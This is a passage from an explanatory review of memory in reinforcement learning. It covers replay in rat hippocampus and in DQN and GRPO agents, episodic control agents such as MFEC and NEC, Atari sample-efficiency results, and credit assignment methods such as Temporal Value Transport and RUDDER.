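Here π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities of choosing action a in state s before and after the replay, and Q_new is the value after it. Need is the number of future visits the agent expects to make to the state, with later visits counting for less:

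Need = Σᵢ γⁱ × (probability of being in s after i steps)

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest value, and γ is 0.9. It will reach a junction in two steps and never return, so the need there is 0.9² = 0.81. It currently values going left at 4 and going right at 2. Replaying one memory would raise the value of going right to 7, so the agent would switch to going right, and the gain would be 7 − 4 = 3. Replaying another would raise the value of going left from 4 to 10, but the agent would go left anyway, so the gain is zero. Replaying a third would raise the value of an action at a distant junction from 0 to 9. The agent's present choice there is worth 1, and it has a 10 per cent chance of reaching that junction in ten steps.

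| Memory | Change in value | Gain | Need | Gain × need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the next junction | 5 | 3 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Left at the next junction | 6 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Distant junction | 9 | 8 | 0.035 | 0.28 |

An agent that went by surprise alone would start with the distant junction and leave the most useful memory until last.

Mattar and Daw simulated an agent on a straight track and in a small maze, and let it replay 20 steps before and after every run. The agent replayed sequences both forwards and backwards, as rats do. After an unexpected reward, gain is highest for the step just taken, then for the one before it, and so on back along the path. Before a run, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. In recordings by Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run, and 395 of 464 reverse sequences came after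 one.

More telling evidence comes from experiments that changed the reward at one end of a track. Rats produced more reverse replay there when the reward increased and less when it was removed, while forward replay hardly changed. If surprise alone drove replay, removing the reward should also have increased it. The theory predicts the decrease because the rat has no better option than to continue along the track, so learning that the reward is gone brings little gain. Learning about an electric shock brings more gain because the rat can avoid the place where it happened, and rats do replay the path to such a place without going there.

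These fits are qualitative, and the theory does not explain how a brain could find the best memory to replay, since an agent can calculate gain only if it already knows how a replay would change its choices. The simulated agent also started with every possible transition in its maze, including ones it had never tried, and the mathematics is the same whether a replayed step comes from one remembered occasion or from general knowledge of the maze. Rats could therefore behave as the theory predicts without episodic memories of particular runs.

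### Planning or upkeep

Some researchers doubt that replay exists to improve choices. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model in which replay follows general principles of memory and serves to strengthen and reorganise what the animal has stored. The model reproduces many of the same findings without assuming that replay improves behaviour. It also fits experiments in which animals replayed routes other than their preferred ones, a result that is hard to explain if replay serves immediate planning.

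There is evidence that replay serves both purposes in people. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people's brains replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, when no choice was coming up, replay favoured paths they had visited less often recently. This later replay looks like protection against forgetting, which is also one reason DQN mixes old transitions into its batches.

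Experiments that interfere with replay to test its function have given conflicting results. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats and impaired their learning of a task that required remembering where they had just been. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* reports no such impairment in tasks that required animals to learn new locations repeatedly. Awake replay may matter for only some kinds of spatial memory, or its effects may take longer to appear than these tasks allowed.

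DQN and the hippocampus are therefore less alike than the shared term "replay" suggests. DQN replays single transitions in shuffled order, which helps keep the network from overwriting what it has learned. The hippocampus replays sequences, which suits linking a reward to the earlier steps on the path that led to it. It can also join pieces of different journeys into a route the animal has never taken. DQN's stored events affect its play only by changing the network's weights, so deleting the buffer after training would not change its moves. When a rat replays a path before running it, however, it may be using the replay to choose where to go.

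Some newer agents do replay stretches of experience. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained vision-language model to pick out promising stretches of an agent's past for replay. Across games and robotics tasks, average success rates were 15 to 57 per cent higher than with earlier methods. The model has general knowledge of what progress looks like, so it can identify a good attempt before the agent's own value estimates reflect it.

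### Reusing a language model's old answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the scores. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Developers normally train the model on each answer once and then discard the answer, even though generating it took a lot of computation.

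Experience replay does not carry over easily from DQN to GRPO. A stored Atari transition stays valid when the policy changes because it records how the game responded to an action, but GRPO adjusts the probabilities of the answers that the model currently tends to write. After many updates, the model may almost never produce an old answer. *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that simply reusing such answers can destabilise training and even hold back improvement.

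Researchers have responded by limiting the age of what they replay. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, remove answers from the buffer once they reach a certain age, and add replayed answers to each batch without displacing the new ones. They replay an answer more often if its advantage is large, whether positive or negative. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is seven times the size of each wrong answer's, so it is replayed most, and the same applies to a single wrong answer among seven right ones. The method beat both ordinary GRPO and simple replay in tests on five sets of mathematics problems with models of three sizes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gentler version of the age limit, in which a stored episode's priority declines as it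 gets older.

Old answers can also help a model that is starting again. In *RLEP* (2025), researchers trained a model until it stopped improving and collected its answers. They then restarted training from the beginning and mixed these answers with the new model's own attempts, which sped up learning. This requires a complete earlier training run, so it is most useful to a developer who has already done one. Most reinforcement learning of language models still relies mainly on fresh answers, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey that attributes this to the huge number of possible outputs, scarce rewards and long tasks.

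## Agents that choose actions from remembered outcomes

An agent that uses episodic control looks up what followed each action in similar situations and takes the action with the best remembered outcome. A single success can therefore change what it does the next time it is in the same situation. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), by contrast, uses its stored events only for training.

### A third way to choose

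In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why a brain would act on memories of single events when it could combine many events into a model of the world, which in principle makes better use of experience. They answered that the model is hard to use. A model-based planner must follow each action to its possible results, then follow the actions available from there, while keeping track of partial answers. In a complicated task, it will have to skip branches or approximate, which will introduce errors into its estimates.

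These errors do the most harm when the planner has little experience. Suppose its estimate of each action's value is typically off by 1. If it has good evidence that one action is worth 8 and another 2, the errors will hardly ever change its choice. But after only a few trials, it should keep both estimates close to the average, perhaps at 5.5 and 4.5, and errors of the same size will often reverse their order.

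Lengyel and Dayan simulated this in small decision trees. The agent chose one of four actions, moved by chance to one of several new states, chose again, and received a reward that depended on where it ended up. The episodic controller stored the sequence of states and actions whenever the reward was larger than it had expected at the start. If it later reached a state from a stored sequence, it repeated the action it had taken there. If several sequences contained that state, it followed the one with the largest reward.

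Early in learning, the episodic controller earned more than a planner that made errors. Its lead lasted longer when each action could lead to four new states rather than two. How long it lasted also depended on the size of the planner's errors, which Lengyel and Dayan chose by hand. With further practice, the controller hardly improved, and the planner overtook it. A planner without errors set the upper limit on performance throughout.

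They did not simulate a model-free learner, such as one that uses Q-learning, but argued that it would do even worse at the start because it updates each value from other values that are still inaccurate. Earlier work by Dayan and others had suggested that model-free learning does best after long experience. On this account, a learner should begin by repeating what worked, then plan, and finally rely on habit. The people in the card game described earlier behaved roughly as the theory predicts, since they relied more on single remembered objects just after the lucky deck changed.

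### A table of best returns

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the proposal into an agent that could play video games. It keeps a table of the states it has visited and the actions it has tried there, and each entry is the highest return that has ever followed that action in that state. The agent works as follows:

1. During a run, it takes the action with the highest value in the table, apart from one random choice in 200 on average.
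2. When the run ends, it works backwards from the last action. The return for each action is G = r + γG′, where r is the reward that followed it and G′ is the return it has just calculated for the next action.
3. It stores G if the table has no entry for that state and action, or if G is higher than the existing entry: Q(s, a) ← max{Q(s, a), G}.
4. If the table is full, it discards the entry that it has gone longest without using.

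In the ten-action corridor described earlier, where Q-learning needed ten runs, one successful run gives every action a value. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the last action gets a value of 10, the one before it 9, and so on back to the first, which gets about 3.9. Blundell and colleagues point out that the backward pass resembles the reverse replay that Foster and Wilson found in rats.

To value an action in a state it has never seen, the agent finds the k most similar states in which it has tried that action and averages their stored returns. If k is 3 and jumping led to returns of 4, 6 and 11 in the three most similar states, the agent values jumping at 7. In the Atari experiments, k was 11. To compare screens with less computation, the agent uses fixed random weights to reduce each screen's 7,056 pixels to 64 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between screens.

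Keeping only the highest return makes the agent optimistic. Suppose it has tried two actions twice each in the same state. The first gave returns of 1 and 7, and the second gave 5 both times. The table holds 7 for the first action and 5 for the second, so the agent prefers the first, even though its average return is 4 rather than 5.

This is not a mistake if the game always responds to the same actions in the same way. In that case, the agent got 1 rather than 7 because it played badly afterwards, and it can get 7 again by repeating the better sequence. If the difference was luck, the stored value is too high and will stay too high, because stored values never fall. The earlier slot machine that pays 10 on one pull in ten would have a value of 10 after its first win, and the agent would choose it over a certain 9. Blundell and colleagues also tried storing the latest return instead of the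 highest, but this did worse in their preliminary tests.

### Repeated screens and unfamiliar mazes

Atari games suit such a table because they involve no chance once a run has started, and each run began from one of only thirty positions. The agent therefore often returned to exactly the same state. Exact matches made up about 10 per cent of its lookups in Frostbite and River Raid, 45 per cent in Space Invaders, 50 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man and 60 per cent in Q*bert. The agent learned faster at first than DQN, DQN with prioritised replay, and A3C, a network-based agent that learns only from its current behaviour. In Q*bert and River Raid, some of these agents eventually overtook it.

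An agent could do well in such games largely by memorising good sequences of moves, so Blundell and colleagues also tested theirs in three-dimensional mazes with a first-person view. The agent started each run in a random place, facing a random direction, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of its lookups found an exact match. It therefore had to rely on similar states, averaging the remembered outcomes from 50 of them.

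In the simplest maze, where the task was to collect apples, the episodic agent learned quickly but A3C ended up with a better strategy. A second maze added lemons, which each took away a point. A3C needed more than 40 million steps to reach a level that the episodic agent reached within 3 million frames. In the third maze, one of four ends held an apple and the others held lemons, and coloured signs at the junctions showed the way. The episodic agent took 20 to 30 million frames to average more than zero, which A3C never did. Rewards were rare in this maze, and the episodic agent could make full use of the few it found.

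These results show that episodic control can work without the agent seeing the same image twice. Moves and rewards in the mazes were as predictable as those in the Atari games, so the results do not show that it can handle randomness.

### Learning which situations are alike

Two nearly identical screens can require different moves, for example if a small bullet is about to hit the player in only one of them. Screens can also differ in ways that don't matter, such as the score in the corner. Random weights treat every pixel alike. Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, had their agent learn from rewards which screens to treat as similar.

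Their agent, known as NEC, passes each screen through a neural network built like DQN's, which turns it into a list of numbers called a key. For every action, the agent has a separate store of up to 500,000 keys, each paired with a value. To estimate what an action is worth now, it finds the 50 stored keys closest to the current one and takes a weighted average of their values. The weight of each neighbour, before the agent scales the weights to sum to 1, is

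w = 1/(d² + δ)

where d is the distance between the two keys, and δ is 0.001, which prevents division by zero when they are identical. Suppose there are only two neighbours, at squared distances of 1 and 4, with values of 10 and 2. Their weights are very nearly 1 and 0.25, or 80 and 20 per cent of the total, and the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

Pritzel and colleagues chose this formula to avoid relying on one memory when none is a good match. For example, two neighbours at squared distances of 101 and 104 would have weights of about 51 and 49 per cent. If the weights instead fell exponentially with squared distance, as e^(−d²), the nearer neighbour would get about 95 per cent whenever the squared distances differed by 3, however far away both were.

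The values themselves come from N-step returns, which combine the rewards that the agent actually received over N steps with an estimate of what follows:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N + γᴺ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state after N steps, and the agent gets the last term by looking up the value of every action in its memory. Suppose N is 3, γ is 0.9, the rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the best action in the state that follows has a value of 4. Then G is 0.81 × 10 + 0.729 × 4, or about 11.0. NEC uses N = 100, which is nearly seven seconds of play, so a reward affects the values of a hundred earlier actions without passing back through them one at a time.

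If the same key is already in the store, the agent moves its value a large part of the way towards the new return. Otherwise it adds a new key and value. Bad results count as well as good ones, which makes NEC less optimistic than a table of best returns. The agent also trains on small batches of recent experience, as DQN does, which slowly adjusts the network that produces the keys. States with similar returns can then end up with similar keys. The slow network and fast store resemble the two systems in complementary learning systems theory.

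NEC's lookup, which averages 50 memories before every move, is less like human recall. Lengyel and Dayan had considered weighting all similar episodes by their closeness, but thought it psychologically implausible because people find it difficult to recall several closely related events. Averaging several past rewards also didn't explain people's choices among slot machines any better than sampling one.

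Pritzel and colleagues compared their agent with others on 57 Atari games. The table below gives the median score across the games, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score.

| Frames of play | DQN | Prioritised replay | Table of best returns | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7 | −2.4 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| 4 million | 2.4 | 2.7 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 10 million | 15.7 | 22.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
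| 20 million | 26.8 | 38.6 | 55.9 | 72.0 |
| 40 million | 52.7 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 83.3 |

After a million frames, or four to five hours of play, both episodic agents had learned something useful in most games, while DQN was still no better than random. At 40 million frames, or 185 hours, prioritised replay was ahead, with a mean score across games of 332.3 against NEC's 144.8. Prioritised replay did far better than a human in some games.

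Some of NEC's advantage came from training on the real game scores rather than from its memory. To keep training stable, DQN and similar agents treat every reward above 1 as 1. In Ms. Pac-Man they therefore gain no more from catching a ghost than from eating a dot, and they mostly collect dots, while NEC learned to chase the ghosts. But NEC also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where no reward is larger than 1, so using the real scores can't explain its advantage there.

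The quick spread of rewards cannot explain the early lead by itself either. Two other agents in the comparison also passed rewards back over many steps but had no episodic store, and both had median scores just below zero after a million frames. The table of best returns reached 12.8 without learned keys, which suggests that much of the early gain came from the lookup, though Pritzel and colleagues did not test the parts of NEC separately.

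### The early lead and the later plateau

Episodic control learns quickly at first because it can use a good result as soon as it has stored it, while a network needs many small updates. Its later plateau has several causes, and *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning* (Zeng, Diekmann and colleagues, 2023) showed an important one by comparing three agents. The first used a table of best returns, the second was a DQN with replay, and the third was a DQN that learned from each step once, as it happened, and then discarded it.

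The agents had to find a hidden goal in four simulated mazes of increasing size. Each agent completed 50 separate runs of 500 trials in each maze. The episodic agent learned fastest in every maze, followed by the agent with replay and then the agent without memory. The difference grew with the size of the maze. After about 80 trials, the episodic and replay agents could solve even the largest maze, while the agent without memory could solve only the smaller ones.

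But by the end, the agent with replay had found the shortest routes. The largest maze had a tunnel that led to the goal by a longer path, and 26 of the 50 episodic agents settled on it, compared with 2 of the 50 with replay. An agent that wandered into the tunnel was likely to reach the goal, because the walls left it few other ways to go. The shorter route crossed open space and was harder to find by chance. The episodic agent repeated the first route that worked and then explored little. The agent with replay learned more slowly and saw more of the maze before it settled on a route.

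Zeng and colleagues also separated two benefits of replay that the original DQN experiments had not distinguished, which were breaking up the order of events and using each event many times. One version of DQN trained on a single random past event at each step. This broke up the order of events but used no more data than the agent without memory, and it learned no faster than that agent. Another version trained on 32 past events, but only at every 32nd step, and did only slightly better. Replaying 32 events at every step made learning much faster, so in these mazes replay helped mainly by letting the agent use each event many times.

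If episodic agents settle too early, better exploration should help them. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy Mellowmax Episodic Control* (Sarrico, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) replaced the occasional random move with a rule that tries promising actions more often than poor ones and adjusts the amount of randomness to the state. Used with the table of best returns, this rule raised the average score from 3,896 to 11,610 in Q*bert and from 4,178 to 6,968 in Ms. Pac-Man, but lowered it from 17 to 7 in Pong.

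The gain in Q*bert looks less impressive next to the score of 12,500 that Pritzel and colleagues had reported for the same kind of table with the simple exploration rule. Sarrico and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results. They think this may be because they lacked the computing power for the very large memories of the original studies and used 100,000 entries instead. Good exploration may have partly made up for the small memory, but Sarrico and colleagues also changed other settings, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

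Longer runs are another reason for the plateau. The agent updates its table of best returns only when a run ends. As the agent improves, its runs get longer, and Blundell and colleagues found that each one then brought relatively less new experience. The agent also has only nearby memories to use when it reaches a new part of the game, while a network may have learned something in earlier levels that applies there.

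Lengyel and Dayan saw a similar plateau in their simulations, and expected a brain to switch to another system by that point. The artificial agents have no such system. NEC trains a network throughout, but the network only produces keys, and the agent still chooses every action by lookup. An agent built more closely on the 2007 proposal would also learn values in the ordinary way and switch to using them once they were reliable.

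### When forgetting helps

The designers of these agents discarded old entries to save space. In *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards (2022) found that discarding them can also improve an agent's choices. Their agents looked for a reward in four simulated environments, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some with walls. The agents started each run in a random square and had 250 steps to find the reward. For each square, they stored the latest return from each action. When they reached a square with no entry, they used the most similar entry in memory.

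The result depended on how the agents represented the squares. In one group, neighbouring squares had similar codes, like the overlapping activity of a rat's place cells, while in the other, every code was unrelated. The two groups did equally well when memory had room for every square. When agents with related codes could keep only 60 to 70 per cent of the squares and overwrote the oldest entries first, they did slightly better than with full memory in most of the environments. With unrelated codes, any limit made performance worse, because the most similar entry could come from anywhere on the grid. When those agents could keep only 25 per cent of the squares, they did little better than agents that moved at random.

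A little forgetting helps because old entries can be out of date. If an agent visits a corner of the grid once, early on, and wanders for a long time before it finds the reward, it stores a poor return for its action there. With unlimited memory, that entry stays until the agent tries the action again. If the agent has forgotten the corner, it uses a fresher memory from a nearby square, which probably leads it in a better direction. Agents with moderate forgetting chose more consistent directions in neighbouring squares and took slightly shorter paths.

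The gain disappeared when the agents deleted entries at random. Deleting the oldest entries mostly removed squares at the edges and kept the squares that the agents passed through often, near the reward and in the gaps between walls. Random deletion was just as likely to remove a square that many routes depended on as any other.

The benefit was small, and it came in a task where every square had a reasonable substitute next to it. The experiment still supports the idea that people forget for reasons other than a lack of space. It also shows that episodic control depends heavily on retrieving the right memory. *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result with simulated agents. Retrieval helped the agents use what they had learned when the present context resembled the stored one, but without a good way to select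 memories, they retrieved only noise.

### Sample efficiency on Atari now

Most researchers now measure sample efficiency on Atari with the Atari 100k test, which gives an agent 100,000 actions (400,000 frames, or about two hours of play) in each of 26 games. This is less than half the amount of play in the first row of NEC's results above. In 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human scores on both mean and median under this limit. DQN had a similar mean and a lower median after 500 times as much play.

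EfficientZero learns a model of the game and searches through possible moves before it acts, so it is model-based. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reached a similar level without planning. Its agent, BBF, is a distant descendant of DQN and uses a much larger network. The table gives scores as percentages of a human's.

| Agent | Year | Main method | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search in a learned model | 116 | 190 |
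| BBF | 2023 | Heavy replay, large network | 92 | 225 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Search in a learned model | 129 | 243 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | Replay, several networks | 105 | 180 |

The figures for the second EfficientZero come from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), and those for BBF and the newest agent come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on this test. The order of the other agents depends on the measure. *MINT* (2026) lists BBF at 103 and the first EfficientZero at 102 on the average of the middle half of all results.

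None of these agents chooses its moves by looking up remembered returns. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists the techniques behind BBF and the paper's own extension of it, including prioritised replay, large networks and multi-step returns, but no episodic lookup. The extended agent averages the estimates of five networks, each with its own replay buffer. It achieved an interquartile mean score of 96, against 84 for BBF with the same amount of replay, and took about eight times as much computation.

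These replay-based agents still depend on stored experience, and they use it much more than DQN did. BBF does best with eight updates per action, 32 times as many as DQN. This much repetition can make a network overfit to its early experience, so BBF periodically resets part of its network and retrains it. However, Chen and colleagues found that their agent did worse in some games with eight updates per action than with four.

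Episodic control's early advantage on Atari came largely from learning more from each event than DQN could. Agents that use heavy replay and learned models now do the same without episodic control's plateau in performance. Comparisons with NEC's old results are rough, because the newer agents are tested on 26 games, an easier set that excludes games needing advanced exploration. But the best agents now reach a median score above human level with less play than NEC needed to reach 17 per cent of the human score.

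Researchers still work on episodic control, often to aid a network rather than replace it. *Learning From Failures* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes several such hybrids. EMDQN combines remembered returns with ordinary value learning, and EMAC does the same for robots whose movements vary continuously. EMU learns which situations are alike in ways that matter to the task, and BEMG uses stored successful attempts to guide the choice of action directly. Lookup is also attractive when retraining a network after every event would take too much computation. Some language agents now score their written memories by the results that followed.

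## Crediting past actions by recalling them

In episodic control, an agent recalls past situations to choose its next action. People also recall the past to work out where they went wrong. Someone who gets soaked on the way home may remember leaving her umbrella by the door that morning, and will probably take it next time. She doesn't blame more recent actions, such as eating lunch, that had nothing to do with getting wet.

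Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, treat recalling past actions as a form of mental time travel and argue that it helps people with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport (TVT), credits an old action when the agent retrieves a memory of it. They offer TVT as an account of how dwelling on the past can change future behavior, though not as a model of the brain.

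### A reward thirty seconds away

The agents in these experiments took 15 steps a second. In a typical task, an agent can pick up a key in the first five seconds, but it then spends 30 seconds collecting apples before it can use the key to earn 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward of 10 that is 450 steps away is worth 10 × 0.96⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.0000001, so the agent has practically no reason to pick up the key.

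Discounting less, with a factor of 0.998, raises the value of the same reward to about 4, but it also makes the apples count. Each of 120 squares has an apple with a probability of 0.3, and each apple is worth 5 points. An agent that collects them all earns 180 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 25, so the 10 points from the key are hard to detect against that variation. It would take about 50 runs with the key and 50 without it for the difference between the two averages to reach twice its standard error.

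Hung and colleagues express the problem as a signal-to-noise ratio. Their agents learn a policy directly, by making an action more likely when the return that followed was better than predicted, and less likely when it was worse. For behaviour in the first phase, the ratio is roughly

S / (V × C + N)

Here S is the squared size of the average update, V is the variance of the total reward from apples, C does not depend on the rewards, and N is the variance the updates would have without the apples. When V is large, doubling it halves the ratio, and the agent needs about twice as many runs to learn equally well.

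### The Reconstructive Memory Agent

TVT works on top of the Reconstructive Memory Agent, which stores its experience and learns when to look things up. At every step, the agent compresses the current image, its last action and its last reward into a list of 200 numbers, which it adds to its memory. The memory is empty at the start of each run, so the agent can recall only earlier moments of the same run. What it has learned from previous runs is in its network's weights.

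To read from memory, the agent produces three search keys and compares each with every stored list. Each read returns a weighted average of the 50 best matches, in which memory i has the weight

wᵢ = e^(βcᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βcⱼ)

where cᵢ is the similarity between the memory and the search key, and β is the read strength, which the network also sets. With β near zero, the agent gets a blur of 50 memories. With β = 2, a perfect match counts about 7 times as much as a memory with a similarity of zero, and with β = 10, about 22,000 times as much.

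The agent is called reconstructive because it has to rebuild the image, action and reward from the 200 numbers. This makes it keep details that have no obvious use at the time. It also predicts the value of its current state, and it learns to retrieve memories that improve its predictions and its choice of actions.

Hung and colleagues first tested the memory on a task called Passive Visual Match. The agent faces a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then chooses among four squares. The matching colour earns 10 points and any other earns 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The Reconstructive Memory Agent learned to choose correctly, and lengthening the delay from zero to 60 seconds hardly changed the number of runs it needed to learn the task. An agent with no external memory did little better than chance, and one with a memory that did not reconstruct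 its observations also did worse than the full agent.

The memory part of this task is hard, but credit assignment is easy because the agent sees the square whatever it does and makes the choice that earns the reward just before receiving it. A discount factor of 0.96 is therefore enough.

### How value travels back

TVT changes the rewards that the agent trains on. After each run, it proceeds as follows:

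1. It finds the strong reads, which are those with a read strength of at least 2. If the strength stays that high for several steps, it uses only the strongest moment.
2. It ignores a read if the memory with the most weight is less than 25 steps old, since ordinary discounting can deal with such short delays.
3. For each remaining read, it looks up how much weight each past step received.
4. To the reward at each step more than 25 steps before the read, it adds α × read weight × the value predicted just after the read. The constant α is 0.9.
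5. The agent then trains on the altered rewards in the usual way, with a discount factor of 0.96.

Suppose the agent reaches the door with the key, reads from memory, and predicts a value of 8. If half the weight of the read is on the step where it picked up the key, TVT adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 to the reward for that step. The game gave no reward for picking up the key, but the agent now trains as if it had given 3.6 points. Ordinary discounting passes some of this back to earlier steps, so a turn towards the key ten steps before the pickup gains about 2.4.

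The agent has to discover which moments to recall. Early in training, it picks up the key by accident in a few runs. It then learns to recall the first room when it reaches the door, because this helps it predict whether the door will open. Once these memory reads are strong enough, they send value back to the first room, and the agent starts to pick up the key more often. In a related task, the reads did become strong before the agent reliably earned the final reward.

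### Keys, colours and unknown objects

Hung and colleagues compared agents with and without transport on several tasks in three-dimensional rooms. Each task included at least 30 seconds of apple collecting.

| Task | Useful early behaviour | Later reward | Memory agent with TVT | Memory agent without TVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find a coloured square in one of two rooms | 10 for the matching colour, 1 for another | Searched for the square | Wandered, and scored about 4.5 |
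| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | 10 behind a locked door | Learned to fetch the key | Did not fetch it reliably |
| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Pick up a key, then use it to see a coloured square | 10 for the matching colour, 1 for another | Solved it reliably | Matched colours at chance level |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to learn which are good | 20 for each good object, −10 for each bad one | Usually tested all three | Tested about one |

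In Active Visual Match, the agent without TVT scored above chance only because it sometimes happened to see the square. When apples were worth nothing, it could learn the task with a discount factor close to 1. It learned slowly when they were worth 1 point and failed when they were worth 5. The agent with TVT learned the 5-point version faster than the agent without TVT learned the version without apple rewards.

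Key-to-Door gives the clearest evidence that random rewards were the problem. Even a simpler agent with no external memory could learn to fetch the key if it barely discounted future rewards and the apple rewards varied little. It did worse as the variance of those rewards rose from 25 to 361. It also learned better when every run had exactly 36 apples than when the number varied around 36, although the average reward was the same. TVT uses discounting to remove the noise from the apples, then uses transport to add back the distant reward that matters. Over 20 runs, the return it used in the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the undiscounted return.

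TVT did equally well when the key was blue instead of black, so the key and the door did not need to look alike. It also worked with penalties. In a task where a red key led to a loss of 1 point, a blue key to a loss of 10, and no key to a loss of 20, the agent learned to take the red key.

Key-to-Door-to-Match has five phases. Two are 15-second spells of apple collecting, so the agent must transfer value back twice, once across each spell. If the agent expects 10 points at the end and each memory read puts all its weight on the right moment, seeing the square gains 9 points and picking up the key gains 8.1.

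In Latent Information Acquisition, touching an object early on makes it disappear and shows whether it is good or bad, but earns no points. Hung and colleagues report in the 2019 published version that agents without transport later touched all the objects, good or bad, and earned about 15 points. An agent that knew which objects were good could average 30. The TVT agent learned to sweep the room for objects, whereas the ordinary memory agent usually went to the same corner. This result is the most interesting because the useful early behaviour was gathering information rather than changing anything in the world.

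### When transport does not help

TVT adds reward that the game never gave. If the agent reads an old memory strongly for some other reason, the remembered moment gets credit it may not deserve, and the agent may learn to repeat whatever it was doing then. A small penalty on strong reads discourages this but does not prevent it. Hung and colleagues call the method heuristic. They tested it on three tasks in which ordinary discounting should work well. TVT made no difference when the agent had to collect mushrooms in varied terrain. It slightly lowered the final score in a maze where the agent had to return to the same goal repeatedly. It slowed learning and lowered the final score when the agent had to remember which direction went with each picture.

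Recall cannot help an agent that has never succeeded. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must carry out a long sequence of actions before seeing any reward, and Hung and colleagues found that their method never began transporting value back to earlier actions.

They also acknowledge that TVT learns slowly, while people can sometimes connect a cause with a distant effect very quickly. The agent stores each moment immediately, but it needs many runs to learn which moments to retrieve and many more to change its behaviour. It therefore lacks the fast early learning that made episodic control attractive.

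### Dividing a reward among its causes

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) handles delayed rewards by training a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to predict a run's total return at every step. It does not search a store of memories. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the prediction rises from 2 to 8 when the agent picks up a key, the agent immediately receives 6 points. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the game's actual total, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same. TVT has no such guarantee, because it adds 3.6 points for the key on top of the reward behind the door. RUDDER improved a standard agent's final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23, with the clearest gains in games with long delays, such as Bowling. The network takes extra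 time to train, has trouble with very long runs, and may introduce misleading rewards.

RUDDER has had several successors. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the return equally among all the steps in a run. This can work over many runs, because useful actions turn up more often in runs with high returns.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, went back to a store of past moments but avoided two weaknesses of TVT. TVT cannot divide a reward among several events that each contributed a part of it. It also needs the early event and the later read to fall within the same stretch of experience during training, which is impractical when the delay is very long. Their agent learns to predict each reward as

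r ≈ b(present) + g(present) × Σ c(past moment)

Here b is the reward that the present situation predicts by itself, c is the contribution of each past moment, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether past contributions matter now. Suppose an agent catches seven balls and receives 7 points at the end. If the prediction is accurate, c will be about 1 for each catch. Once the agent has used its memories to learn this value, it can reward itself as soon as it catches a ball, without recalling earlier moments, because c depends only on the moment of the catch.

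With 20 balls per run, this agent learned to catch them all, while an ordinary agent averaged 13. It also learned to fetch the key in a smaller version of Key-to-Door. In Atari Skiing, where the penalties for missed gates arrive together at the end, it reached human performance in 1/25 as many steps as the previous record holder. That figure comes from the best runs, and Raposo and colleagues saw large differences between runs. They also warn that when several moments predict the same reward, the agent may credit any of them.

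### More memory and better comparisons

A larger memory does not solve credit assignment by itself. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) tested Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that separate memory from credit assignment. Transformers let agents use information from up to 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. *RLBenchNet* (2025) is more favourable, and reports that some Transformers and Mamba-2, a newer type of network, did well on a task where the agent has to find a key and open a door. However, that task has no long period of unrelated rewards between the key and the door.

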